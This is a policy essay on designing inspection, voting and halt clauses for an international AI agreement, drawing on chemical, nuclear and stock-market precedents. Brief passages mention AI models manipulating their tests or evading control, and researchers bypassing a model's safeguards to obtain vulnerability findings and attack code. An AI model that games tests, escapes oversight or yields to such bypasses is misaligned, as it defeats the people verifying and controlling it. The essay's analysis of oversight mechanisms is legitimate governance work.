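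Several of these measures would suit B's data centre. Inspectors could choose servers at random, as they choose buildings at a chemical plant. If B had fitted hidden network cables to 100 of its 6,250 servers, inspectors who opened 100 at random would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one. B could cover the parts of the cooling system it considered secret, as long as inspectors could still see the chips and cables. The secure facility that re-runs some of B's work and reports only whether the results match is much like the restricted analysis of samples.

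Logging off computers would hide more in a data centre, where most of the evidence is in the computers, than at a chemical plant, where it is in tanks, pipes and drains. If B could shut its computers down in the name of managed access, the inspectors would find 50,000 idle chips. The clause could allow B to lock its screens but forbid it to stop jobs, restart chips or delete records from the notice until the inspectors leave. B would need an exception for emergencies such as a cooling failure, and should have to report any use of it immediately.

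B would also worry about who the inspectors were. The convention keeps nationals of both the accuser and the accused off the team. The accuser may send an observer if the accused agrees, and the final report records any refusal. A might send an engineer from its leading AI company, who could learn a lot by walking through B's chip hall, so B would probably refuse. If a sensor reading had triggered the inspection instead of a request from A, there would be no accuser to send an observer.

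### Why no state has asked for one

In its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025), the OPCW confirmed that no member had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. That still appears to be true. In two prominent disputes since then, over Sudan and the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the complaining states chose gentler procedures.

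At the Chemical Weapons Convention's first review conference, in 2003, the United States accused Iran of holding a stockpile of chemical weapons, which Iran denied. The United States could have named a site and asked for an inspection, but it never did, and the accusation remained unresolved.

Syria is the clearest example, because its government joined the convention in 2013 and chemical attacks continued. On 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in the town of Douma. A week later, the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they associated with Syria's chemical weapons. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden argues that the three countries should have requested a challenge inspection instead, since they knew enough about the sites to attack them. If they had made the request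 on 8 April, inspectors could have entered the sites by about 13 April, before the missile strikes, provided that the inspectors could have travelled within 12 hours and Syria had respected the deadlines.

One of the three targets was the Barzah research centre near Damascus, which OPCW inspectors already visited twice a year. Their two most recent inspections had found no banned chemicals or suspicious activity. Greengarden doubts that these results cleared the site. Before the first visit, in 2017, Syria had received ten days' notice and then postponed the inspection over security concerns, so it had more than five weeks to remove anything incriminating. Inspectors also did not see the whole site. A challenge inspection would have given Syria much less warning, but Syria was at war and could have cited security concerns again.

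In May 2026, with the support of Syria's new authorities, inspectors found dozens of chemical munitions at undeclared locations in the country (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). They included rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). A challenge inspection would have found these munitions earlier only if the accusing country had known where to send the inspectors.

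Governments rarely explain why they have not requested an inspection, so their reasons must be inferred from the circumstances. They may fear retaliation, since a state that requests an inspection may receive a request in return, perhaps for a laboratory or military base that it would hate to open. This is plausible for the United States, which has many such places. It explains less about the case of Sudan, where the army is accused of using chlorine in a civil war. Chad, Mauritania, Benin and Guinea-Bissau had asked Sudan for clarification by July 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 109th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2025). Sudan would probably gain little by inspecting laboratories in Benin, although Chad, its neighbour, might fear other kinds of retaliation.

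States may also hesitate to reveal intelligence. The accuser has to describe the information behind its suspicion, and naming a particular building may expose a source even if the rest of the request is vague. That may well have mattered in Syria. But in the Sudanese case, a good deal of evidence is already public. According to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), the Washington Post has described videos, documents and messages that point to a secret stock of chlorine weapons. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since.

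The risk of finding nothing seems a stronger explanation, because every accuser faces it. Inspectors who arrive too late, or at the wrong building, may leave a guilty state looking innocent. Even finding chlorine might not prove a violation, since it is a common industrial chemical and counts as a weapon under the convention only if someone intends to use it as one. After the inspection, the council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and, if so, whether the accuser should pay part of the cost.

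States also have easier options, such as asking the council under Article IX to obtain an explanation from another member, which must reply within ten days. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain did this on 5 March 2026, having concluded that Navalny was poisoned with the toxin epibatidine in a Russian prison in 2024. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called on Russia to answer their questions fully. Russia replied on 13 March, within the deadline. France wrote to the council again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). That was 60 days after the request, the point at which a state with unresolved doubts can ask for a special conference of all members. A challenge inspection would have been a poor alternative here, since searching a prison two years after a poisoning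 was unlikely to reveal much.

The OPCW has also sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain, Malaysia and elsewhere without a request for a challenge inspection. These missions have done useful work, but the gentler procedures can take a long time. In Sudan's case, the director-general said in November 2026 that the OPCW had offered technical assistance and the council was still reviewing the matter. That was at least 16 months after the four African states made their requests. Sudan has had a seat on the council during the review and will lose it in May 2027 (Matiashe, 2026, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan*). Excluding the accused state from a vote on a challenge inspection therefore has some practical importance.

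The last two explanations fit the evidence best, and they reinforce each other, because a state that fears an empty result will prefer a procedure in which such a result does it little harm. The right to request an inspection may still be useful despite the lack of requests. Some states may have destroyed their weapons because they feared a surprise visit, and nobody could count those cases.

An inspection might also start late because some members have not made the arrangements they were supposed to make in advance. By the end of May 2025, 51 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies that inspectors could use. Only 51 had issued permanent clearance numbers for unscheduled aircraft. The OPCW warned that these gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond quickly.

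### Why the test-ban treaty requires 30 votes

Unlike the chemical treaty, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a worldwide network of sensors. The network is designed to have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, most of which already work. Seismometers, underwater microphones and low-frequency sound sensors detect explosions, while other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. But even a very suspicious reading does not oblige any state to admit inspectors. A member state must request an inspection, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council must approve it within 96 hours.

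If 25 members vote for an inspection, five vote against it and 21 abstain, the inspection does not take place. Under the chemical treaty's rule, opponents in the same council would need 39 votes to stop it, so the inspection would go ahead.

The 30-vote requirement came out of a dispute at the negotiations in Geneva. The United States and other Western countries wanted what diplomats called a "red light" procedure, like that of the chemical treaty, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the council stopped it. China wanted a "green light" procedure, in which two thirds of the council, or 34 members, would have to approve. It feared that other states would use inspections to spy on it, and it also objected to requests based on foreign intelligence. The chairman, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, proposed requiring a simple majority, or 26 votes. China thought this still made approval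 too easy, and in the summer of 1996 it settled with the United States on 30, halfway between 26 and 34.

The treaty reverses the rule once an inspection has begun. The inspectors must submit a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless at least 26 members, a majority of the whole council, vote within 72 hours to end it.

Inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request, and preparations begin before the council votes, so the council's 96 hours do not all add to the delay. The deadline is short partly because some of the radioactive gases that would prove a nuclear test decay within weeks. Records in a data centre can be deleted in seconds, so even six days would be slow unless the state had to preserve them.

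The treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it. So nobody has used the voting rule in a real dispute. The compromise over the rule is still a warning for AI negotiators, because governments that were willing to accept permanent sensors insisted on a vote before sensor readings could lead to an inspection on their territory.

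### What the Uppsala scores measure

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) tries to compare the strength of verification in different treaties. It came out of the same April 2026 event in Uppsala as the inspection proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues. It scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables, one of which is how automatically inspections are triggered. The number of verification mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access have the highest weights, at 2.0 each. Automatic triggers have a weight of 1.5, as does the number of stages in a weapon's life that the agreement covers. The independence of the inspectors and provisions for states' own means of monitoring, such as satellites, have lower weights. Automatic triggers therefore make up at most about a fifth of the total weight.

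Agreements between Washington and Moscow scored highest. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 58.7, its successor New START 56.8 and the INF Treaty 53.7. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.8, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, scored 18.8. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Each superpower could demand strict checks because it had to accept the same checks in return.

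The ranking is a useful survey of what negotiators have been willing to sign, but it is weak evidence of whether the provisions worked. The INF Treaty came third, although its inspections had ended in 2001, long before the dispute over the Russian missile. The weights are also a matter of judgement, so the group built an interactive tool that lets readers change them. The scores came from a two-day event, so their decimal places deserve little confidence.

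Wan and colleagues use "automatic" for inspections that states cannot delay or refuse, whether or not an anomaly triggers them. They attribute part of the Open Skies Treaty's relatively high score, 36.5, to its automatic triggers. Under that treaty, states may fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory a fixed number of times a year. A state decides when to fly, without a vote, and no sensor triggers the flight.

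These quotas let a state request an inspection without accusing anyone. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without giving a reason, and the two countries carried out more than 300 before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Over a longer period, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested no challenge inspections. The treaties differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the contrast suggests that states use inspections more readily when a request does not imply an accusation.

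It is less clear that neutral inspectors solve the problem. Using the same database, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Watches?* that institutions rather than rival states carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenge verification, although institutions run only 21% of all mechanisms. They take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters in hostile situations. It may well matter to the state being inspected, but the OPCW is such an institution, and its credibility has not led any member to request a challenge inspection.

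### Each rule at B's data centre

The table applies the four rules to B, with the council of 15. B has 48 hours to hand over its records and another 24 to admit inspectors once the inspection can go ahead. The consensus rule has no deadline, so the table uses an assumed 30 days in the council, as before. It gives the majority 96 hours to approve, as in the test-ban treaty. A vote to block takes place within 12 hours, while the inspectors are travelling.

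| Rule | What B needs to stop the inspection | Days before inspectors enter | Share of a 60-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus to approve | Its own vote | 2 + 30 + 1 = 33 | 55% |
| Majority to approve | Eight members, including itself, who do not vote yes | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | 12% |
| Majority to block | Eight votes to cancel | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 5% |
| No vote | It cannot stop it | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 5% |

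Letting the council vote to block an inspection therefore adds no delay, provided that preparations continue while the members deliberate. But if the inspection starts with a request from A, the three days begin only when A decides to make one. Judging by the history of the chemical treaty, A might take months to decide, or never make the request.

A sensor-based trigger would remove this step and the need to reveal intelligence. If inspectors found a forgotten climate simulation, A would suffer little embarrassment. B would have no particular reason to retaliate against A, since the same rule would apply to A's sites. A request for data could no longer delay an inspection for months, because an inadequate reply would automatically trigger one.

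The parties could still keep a vote to block as a safeguard. The clause might read:

> If the records are late or inadequate, the technical secretariat shall notify the state concerned and inspect the site. The state shall admit inspectors to the chip halls within 24 hours of the notice. Until the inspectors leave, the state shall not stop jobs, delete records or remove chips, except to prevent injury or damage. The council may cancel the inspection within 12 hours of the notice if three quarters of all its members find that the instruments were faulty. The state concerned shall not vote.

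B would need the support of 12 of the other 14 members, who would have to say publicly that the meters were wrong. That should be possible after a bad software update has set off alarms at every site, but very difficult if B alone is under suspicion. The council would rarely need this power if two out of three sensors had to agree and the secretariat checked the records first, as in the earlier example. With one sensor and no records check, false alarms would reach the council every week, and its members would soon start cancelling inspections out of habit.

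China's position in 1996 suggests that some governments will reject inspections without prior approval. If so, negotiators could limit the automatic rule to declared sites, where the secretariat already has instruments and the parties can agree in advance on what inspectors may see. They could also add a small quota of inspections that need no reason. Visits to B's data centre would then be less unusual, and an alarm there would attract less attention.

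Somebody would still have to name an undeclared site, through something like the challenge inspection, because no agreed meter there could set off a trigger. The best voting rule for these cases lets an inspection go ahead unless states vote to block it, even if states are slow to use that rule. If a vote were needed to approve the inspection, a suspected state with a few allies could defeat it. For both declared and undeclared sites, the parties should settle visas, airports, flight clearances and radio frequencies before the agreement takes effect. Otherwise, a state could delay inspectors at the border without refusing them entry.

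## Requiring a temporary halt and deciding when it ends

When inspectors enter B's chip hall on the third day, they may find 21,400 chips running a job that nobody can explain. The job would keep running while they examine it. At the speed assumed earlier, the chips would perform about 5.5 × 10^24 operations in another three days, more than five times the limit in the 2025 draft. A temporary halt would prevent that, but the clause must specify in advance what stops and how it restarts.

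### What can be stopped, and at what cost

A halt can apply to one training run, a whole cluster, the release of a finished model, or a service that people already use.

A training run is fairly easy to stop because developers expect interruptions and regularly save the model's parameters, along with the other data they need to continue. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, mostly because of faults, and resumed from saved copies. If B saves its run every hour, a halt loses at most an hour of training.

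The main cost is that the chips stand idle:

cost = number of chips × price per chip-hour × hours stopped.

A 72-hour halt of 100,000 chips costs $14.4 million, assuming chip time is worth $2 an hour per chip. The owner saves only about $600,000 on electricity, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip and $60 per megawatt-hour. This estimate leaves out the delay to the developer's product, which could be worth more than the chip time.

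Suppose all 200 sites in the earlier example were this large, and every alarm led to a 72-hour halt. With one sensor per site, false alarms would cost about $1.5 billion a year. Under the two-of-three rule, they would cost just over $40 million, and about $2.4 million if a records check came first. Reducing false alarms therefore saves far more than shortening the halt from three days to two.

An interrupted service is harder to put right. A hospital that uses B's model to sort urgent scans cannot treat last week's patients on time, and the price of a chip-hour does not include the hospital's losses. B could move such users to an older model, as long as that model runs on chips that the halt does not cover.

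Delaying a release does less harm than halting a model already in use, since nobody depends on the new model yet. If the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, a later halt cannot recall them, so the trigger for such models has to come before the release.

| What stops | Who bears most of the cost | What happens on restart | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | The developer | The run continues from the saved copy | Inspectors can identify the unexplained job |
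| A whole cluster | Everyone with work on it | Runs continue, but users have lost service | Inspectors cannot tell which chips are doing the hidden work |
| A release | The developer | The model comes out late | Tests before release show a dangerous ability |
| A running service | Its users | Users return, but cannot recover the lost time | The danger comes from people using the model |

### Writing the halt into the clause

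The halt should cover everything in doubt and as little else as possible. Stopping only the 21,400 unexplained chips for 72 hours would cost B about $3.1 million. Stopping all 50,000 would cost $7.2 million and cut off B's customers as well.

A narrow halt should require the stopped chips to stay idle, because if B could give them another job, it might restart the same run under a different name. The power meter that set off the trigger can help confirm that they are idle, since the site's consumption should fall back to a little over 40 megawatts. B should also give the secretariat a hash of the saved copy. If the run later resumes from data with the same hash, the secretariat will know that B has not trained that copy in the meantime, though B could have trained a duplicate at a hidden site.

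Seventy-two hours should be enough to re-run a sample of the job and compare it with B's records. B would also lose little ground to a competitor, since three days is less than 1% of the initial catch-up time in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A 30-day halt would be about 8% of that time and would cost the owner of 100,000 chips $144 million.

The parties also have to decide what happens if the doubt remains after 72 hours. If the halt continues until somebody lifts it, A can keep B's chips idle by dragging out the examination. If it expires automatically, B can hand over nothing and wait for it to end. A clause can deal with both problems by letting the halt expire but pausing the countdown whenever B is late in providing records or access.

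The technical secretariat should certify an early restart, since the decision depends on whether the records account for the power use. If the restart needed the council's consensus, A could veto it. The council could be allowed to extend the halt, but only by voting to approve an extension. A halt is so much more expensive than an inspection that abstentions should count in favour of the restart.

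The drafter also has to decide whether A must halt when B does. A halt on both sides would reassure B that it was not falling behind, and would discourage A from pressing for a very low threshold. But it would double the work lost, and B could then stop A's work by setting off its own alarm. The reassurance is not worth that risk for a three-day halt over a doubtful meter reading. The case for stopping both sides is stronger if a test shows that a new kind of model is dangerous, because A may be building one too.

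A clause for B's data centre might read:

> If the work inspectors have verified 24 hours after entering leaves more than the agreed margin of power unexplained, the state concerned shall within two hours save and stop the unexplained jobs and give the technical secretariat a hash of each saved copy. The chips shall stay idle for 72 hours or until the secretariat certifies that the records account for the excess, whichever is sooner. Hours during which the state withholds records or access do not count toward the 72. The council may extend the halt once, by seven days, if a majority of all its members vote for it. The state concerned shall not vote.

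The inspection clause in the previous section bars B from stopping jobs while inspectors are present, so it would need an exception for this halt. The halt should begin after inspectors enter so that they can record what is running before anyone switches it off. If they enter after three days and the halt begins a day later, B would complete about 7% of a 60-day run before stopping.

### What happened when stock markets tried automatic halts

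For decades, stock exchanges have used trading halts that begin and end automatically. After American share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987, the country's exchanges introduced circuit breakers, rules that stop all trading when an index falls by a set amount. The pause gives traders time to find out what is happening, and trading then resumes without anyone having to certify that it is safe.

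China introduced its own version in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5% in either direction, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index was down 5% soon after 1 p.m. Within about six minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January the index fell 5% in the first 13 minutes and reached the 7% limit about two minutes after the pause, so the market was open for only about 15 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

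The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which a nearby threshold speeds up the fall towards it. If traders expect trading to halt when the index has fallen 7%, those who want to sell will hurry to do so at 6%, and their selling pushes the fall to 7%. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this mechanism in a theoretical paper in 1994. In a more recent model by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, a circuit breaker also makes prices more volatile as the threshold gets closer.

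The timing on 7 January fits this explanation. The index lost about 0.4 percentage points a minute before the pause and about one point a minute after it. But sell orders could also have built up during the pause, which would produce the same acceleration. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large investors. The index also fell sharply without a circuit breaker. It closed more than 7% down on several days in 2015, before the rule existed, and fell about 5% on 11 January 2016, after the regulator had suspended it. The magnet effect probably made the two falls worse, but two days of trading are too few to tell by how much.

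American experience offers a useful comparison, because the thresholds there were once almost as close together as China's.

| Rule | First halt | Next threshold | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 350 points on the Dow Jones index, about 4.5% | 550 points, about 7.1%, which in practice closed the market for the day | 2.6 percentage points |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7%, which closed the market for the day | 2 percentage points |
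| United States, since 2013 | 7% on the S&P 500 index | 13%, which stops trading for another 15 minutes | 6 percentage points |

On 27 October 1997, the Dow fell to the first threshold at 2:36 p.m., which halted trading until 3:06. It reached the second at 3:30, which closed the market for the day. The index rose by more than 4% the next day, which suggests that the early close had not protected investors from much. The limits had become tighter than their designers probably intended, because they were fixed in points and, as the index rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to trigger them. A threshold fixed in FLOP instead becomes looser as training gets more efficient.

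The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 and adopted the present levels in 2013. The market now closes for the day only if the index falls 20%. In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the S&P 500 fell 7% on four of eight trading days, and trading stopped each time. It never reached the second threshold of 13%, although it closed 12% down on 16 March. The market closed early on all three days when the second threshold was close to the first, and on none of the four when it was far away. This is weak evidence that the gap matters, because governments and central banks were also intervening in March 2020.

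A drafter should therefore leave a wide gap between the thresholds for data and for a halt. If B must hand over records at 4 megawatts of unexplained power and halt at 5, searching and copying the logs might use enough power to trigger the halt.

The magnet effect could also appear in AI development. If a dangerous test result in any country would stop all the leading developers, each company would have a reason to get as far as it could before a competitor's result stopped everyone, perhaps by moving chips from serving customers to training. Training takes weeks, so this rush would be slower than a rush to sell shares. A trigger based on B's power meter should not have this effect on an honest state, because an honest state does not expect to set it off.

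### Proposals for halts on capability triggers

AI companies and researchers have mostly discussed halts that depend on what a model can do. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky described "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to have specified protections in place if a model gains a specified dangerous ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company would have to prevent users from obtaining that help. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

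Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had gone further in 2023 with a scheme called coordinated pausing. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses certain work and notifies other developers, who pause related work. They resume only after someone has analysed the danger and the developers have met agreed safety conditions. Alaga and Schuett considered several ways to organise this, from public pressure to a legal requirement, and warned that an agreement among competitors to stop work could conflict with competition law. An agreement between states could remove that obstacle if the states changed their laws to match.

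Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who previously led Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, applies a similar idea to rival states in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026). Under Wagman's proposal, Washington and Beijing would agree on early warning signs, and would slow or pause specified development steps when those signs showed a dangerous ability approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. The two governments would need to agree only on a few outcomes that neither wants, not on values or a general limit on the pace of development.

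The proposal rightly calls for a halt before a model can evade control, since a halt after that may come too late. But only some of the suggested signs would work as triggers. A secretariat could check an unusual increase in computing power against a numerical threshold, but it would have to judge whether a model's attempts to manipulate its tests were becoming "increasingly sophisticated", or whether safeguards were keeping up. Each government would probably judge its own companies more leniently.

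Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed slowing AI development in two essays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. His plan started with placing outside evaluators inside companies, followed by coordination among democracies and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training.

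The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still calls a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable", but it comes closer to a trigger clause. It sets out five principles for legislation. One is to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a federal centre could decide when such a pause was warranted.

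Another principle would limit how quickly AI can improve itself. A company that finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future models more capable. This resembles a market circuit breaker more than the other proposals do, because an event starts the wait, the length is known in advance and nobody has to make an accusation. The law would still have to define "significantly greater", and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

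Anthropic has adopted a shorter version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, although no incident prompted the delay. Safety and security research may continue during the 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

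The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these steps would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait after every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
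| 14-day wait, repeated throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay to the main training run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | No separate estimate |

These numbers come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last one is slightly too low, but the contrast between them is still informative. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the company's researchers keep working, overall progress is delayed by less than half that time. A drafter who wants a halt to slow AI development must therefore restrict research as well as training. This matters less for B's data centre, where the halt only has to pause one suspicious run while inspectors examine it.

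Lifland also doubts that national measures would be enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate an international agreement, and resume slowly if the talks failed. Amodei objects that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The two disagree partly about how soon researchers can learn to control very capable systems, which a trigger clause cannot settle.

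They also differ over what to limit. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block a model until its safeguards improve. Contested judgements about which models to block seem unavoidable to Lifland, because no one can currently measure the risk well. This argument is strong when applied to an international clause, because two rival states can check a cap on computing power more easily than a claim that a model is safe.

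None of these proposals binds a state to halt anything. The if-then commitments are company promises, and no group of developers is known to have adopted coordinated pausing as a binding scheme. Anthropic's delays are its own decisions, and Parekh notes that Amodei describes the steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord that includes audits and internal monitoring. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, reports that the accord creates no legally binding rules, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

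### The forced withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government imposed a legally binding halt in June 2026 without agreed conditions for starting or ending it. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack.

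At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off everyone. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. If an operator cannot apply a halt as narrowly as it is written, the halt will be broader in practice, so drafters should check what operators can do before writing the scope into a clause.

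*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the two sides disagreed about whether there was any danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find too. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported the company on this point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

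As far as the public accounts show, the order did not set a length or a condition for restarting, so the two sides had to negotiate both. On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Government researchers had tested the filter, and Anthropic had promised earlier access to future models and faster reports of security problems.

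The service was somewhat different when it resumed. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter blocked more harmless programming requests, and some users complained that the model had become less useful. A saved training run, by contrast, would have resumed exactly where it stopped. Anthropic's other models had stayed available throughout, which must have limited the harm.

An agreed test might have shortened the dispute. During the suspension, Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, and all of them could produce the demonstration attack. If this result is right, the bypass gave attackers little they did not already have. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The score for added ability could trigger a halt if the parties agreed on the tasks and comparison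 models beforehand and someone other than the developer ran the test.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The order relied on export controls, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether letting someone send questions to a model counts as exporting it. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries but applied to foreign nationals from every country. A lawsuit challenged the order on 23 June. An international agreement could face the same problem if B's government promised to halt a private data centre within two hours and its own courts then blocked the order. Before the agreement takes effect, each party should therefore have a law in force that authorises such halts. The law should let staff, including foreign staff, keep working on the fault. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign access to a model's parameters could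 shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it.

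## Providing for refusal and delay

B's government may ignore these obligations. It can refuse to admit the inspectors, or admit them a week late, when the chips are idle and the logs are gone. The agreement cannot prevent this, because inspectors cannot force their way into a data centre, but it can specify in advance that refusing is a breach and how the other states will respond.

### Making refusal a breach in itself

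In an ordinary dispute, the other parties need experts and evidence to decide whether B carried out a secret training run, and B holds most of the evidence. A trigger clause lets them settle a much easier question, such as whether inspectors entered the chip hall by noon on Thursday. If the inspectors did not get in by then, B has broken the agreement, whether or not it carried out the training run.

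B may still argue that a late inspection is a technicality. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules for international agreements, lets states suspend an agreement after a "material breach", such as violating a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. The clause should therefore state that access is essential and specify when a delay becomes a material breach.

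A refusal does not prove that B trained a model in secret. Under the two-of-three rule described earlier, about 24% of alarms are real. Suppose guilty states refuse inspectors 80% of the time and innocent states 10% of the time. The probability that a refusing state is guilty is then

(0.24 × 0.8) ÷ (0.24 × 0.8 + 0.76 × 0.1) ≈ 72%.

If innocent states refuse half the time, perhaps because inspections expose too many secrets, the probability that B is training in secret falls to about 34%. The secretariat should therefore record only that B failed to admit inspectors, and leave open whether it trained in secret.

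The penalty for refusing also has to be high enough. A guilty B will admit inspectors only if

cost of refusing > probability that inspectors find the run × penalty for the run.

If the penalty for a secret run is 100 units and inspectors would find the run 80% of the time, B's penalty for refusing inspection has to be more than 80 units. Sport already works roughly this way. Under the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who refuses a test normally faces a four-year ban, the same as one who deliberately takes steroids.

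### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985. The treaty barred it from making nuclear weapons and required it to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. The safeguards agreement that set the rules for those checks took effect in April 1992.

The following month, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times, and the plutonium did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same operation. The undeclared amount could have been a few grams or enough for a bomb. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites near the Yongbyon reactor that seemed to hold more waste, and samples from there might have settled the question.

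North Korea's safeguards agreement provided for special inspections, which go beyond routine visits to declared sites. The IAEA could request one if the information North Korea provided, including its explanations, was not adequate for the agency to do its job. Inspectors did not have to show that North Korea had diverted anything to weapons.

- **9 February 1993.** Hans Blix, the IAEA's director-general, requested a special inspection of the two sites. North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme.
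- **25 February.** The IAEA's board of governors decided that access was "essential and urgent", and gave North Korea about a month.
- **12 March.** North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice.
- **1 April.** The board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, and reported it to the UN Security Council.
- **11 May.** The Security Council called on North Korea to reconsider, but imposed no sanctions.
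- **11 June.** After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

The board's wording on 25 February came from paragraph 18 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement. Normally, a state that disputes the need for extra access can insist on consultations and then arbitration. But if the board decides that an action is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to take that action without delay, even if the state has already started a dispute. Paragraph 19 then lets the board report a state to the Security Council if the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. North Korea could not avoid being reported by keeping the inspectors out, since its refusal was what prevented this verification.

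This worked well legally. The board reached its finding 51 days after Blix's request, without having to establish how much plutonium was missing. But 51 days is 85% of a 60-day training run, and much of that time went to giving North Korea two more chances to change its mind. An AI agreement could put the urgent-action rule in the trigger clause, so that no board has to declare each case urgent.

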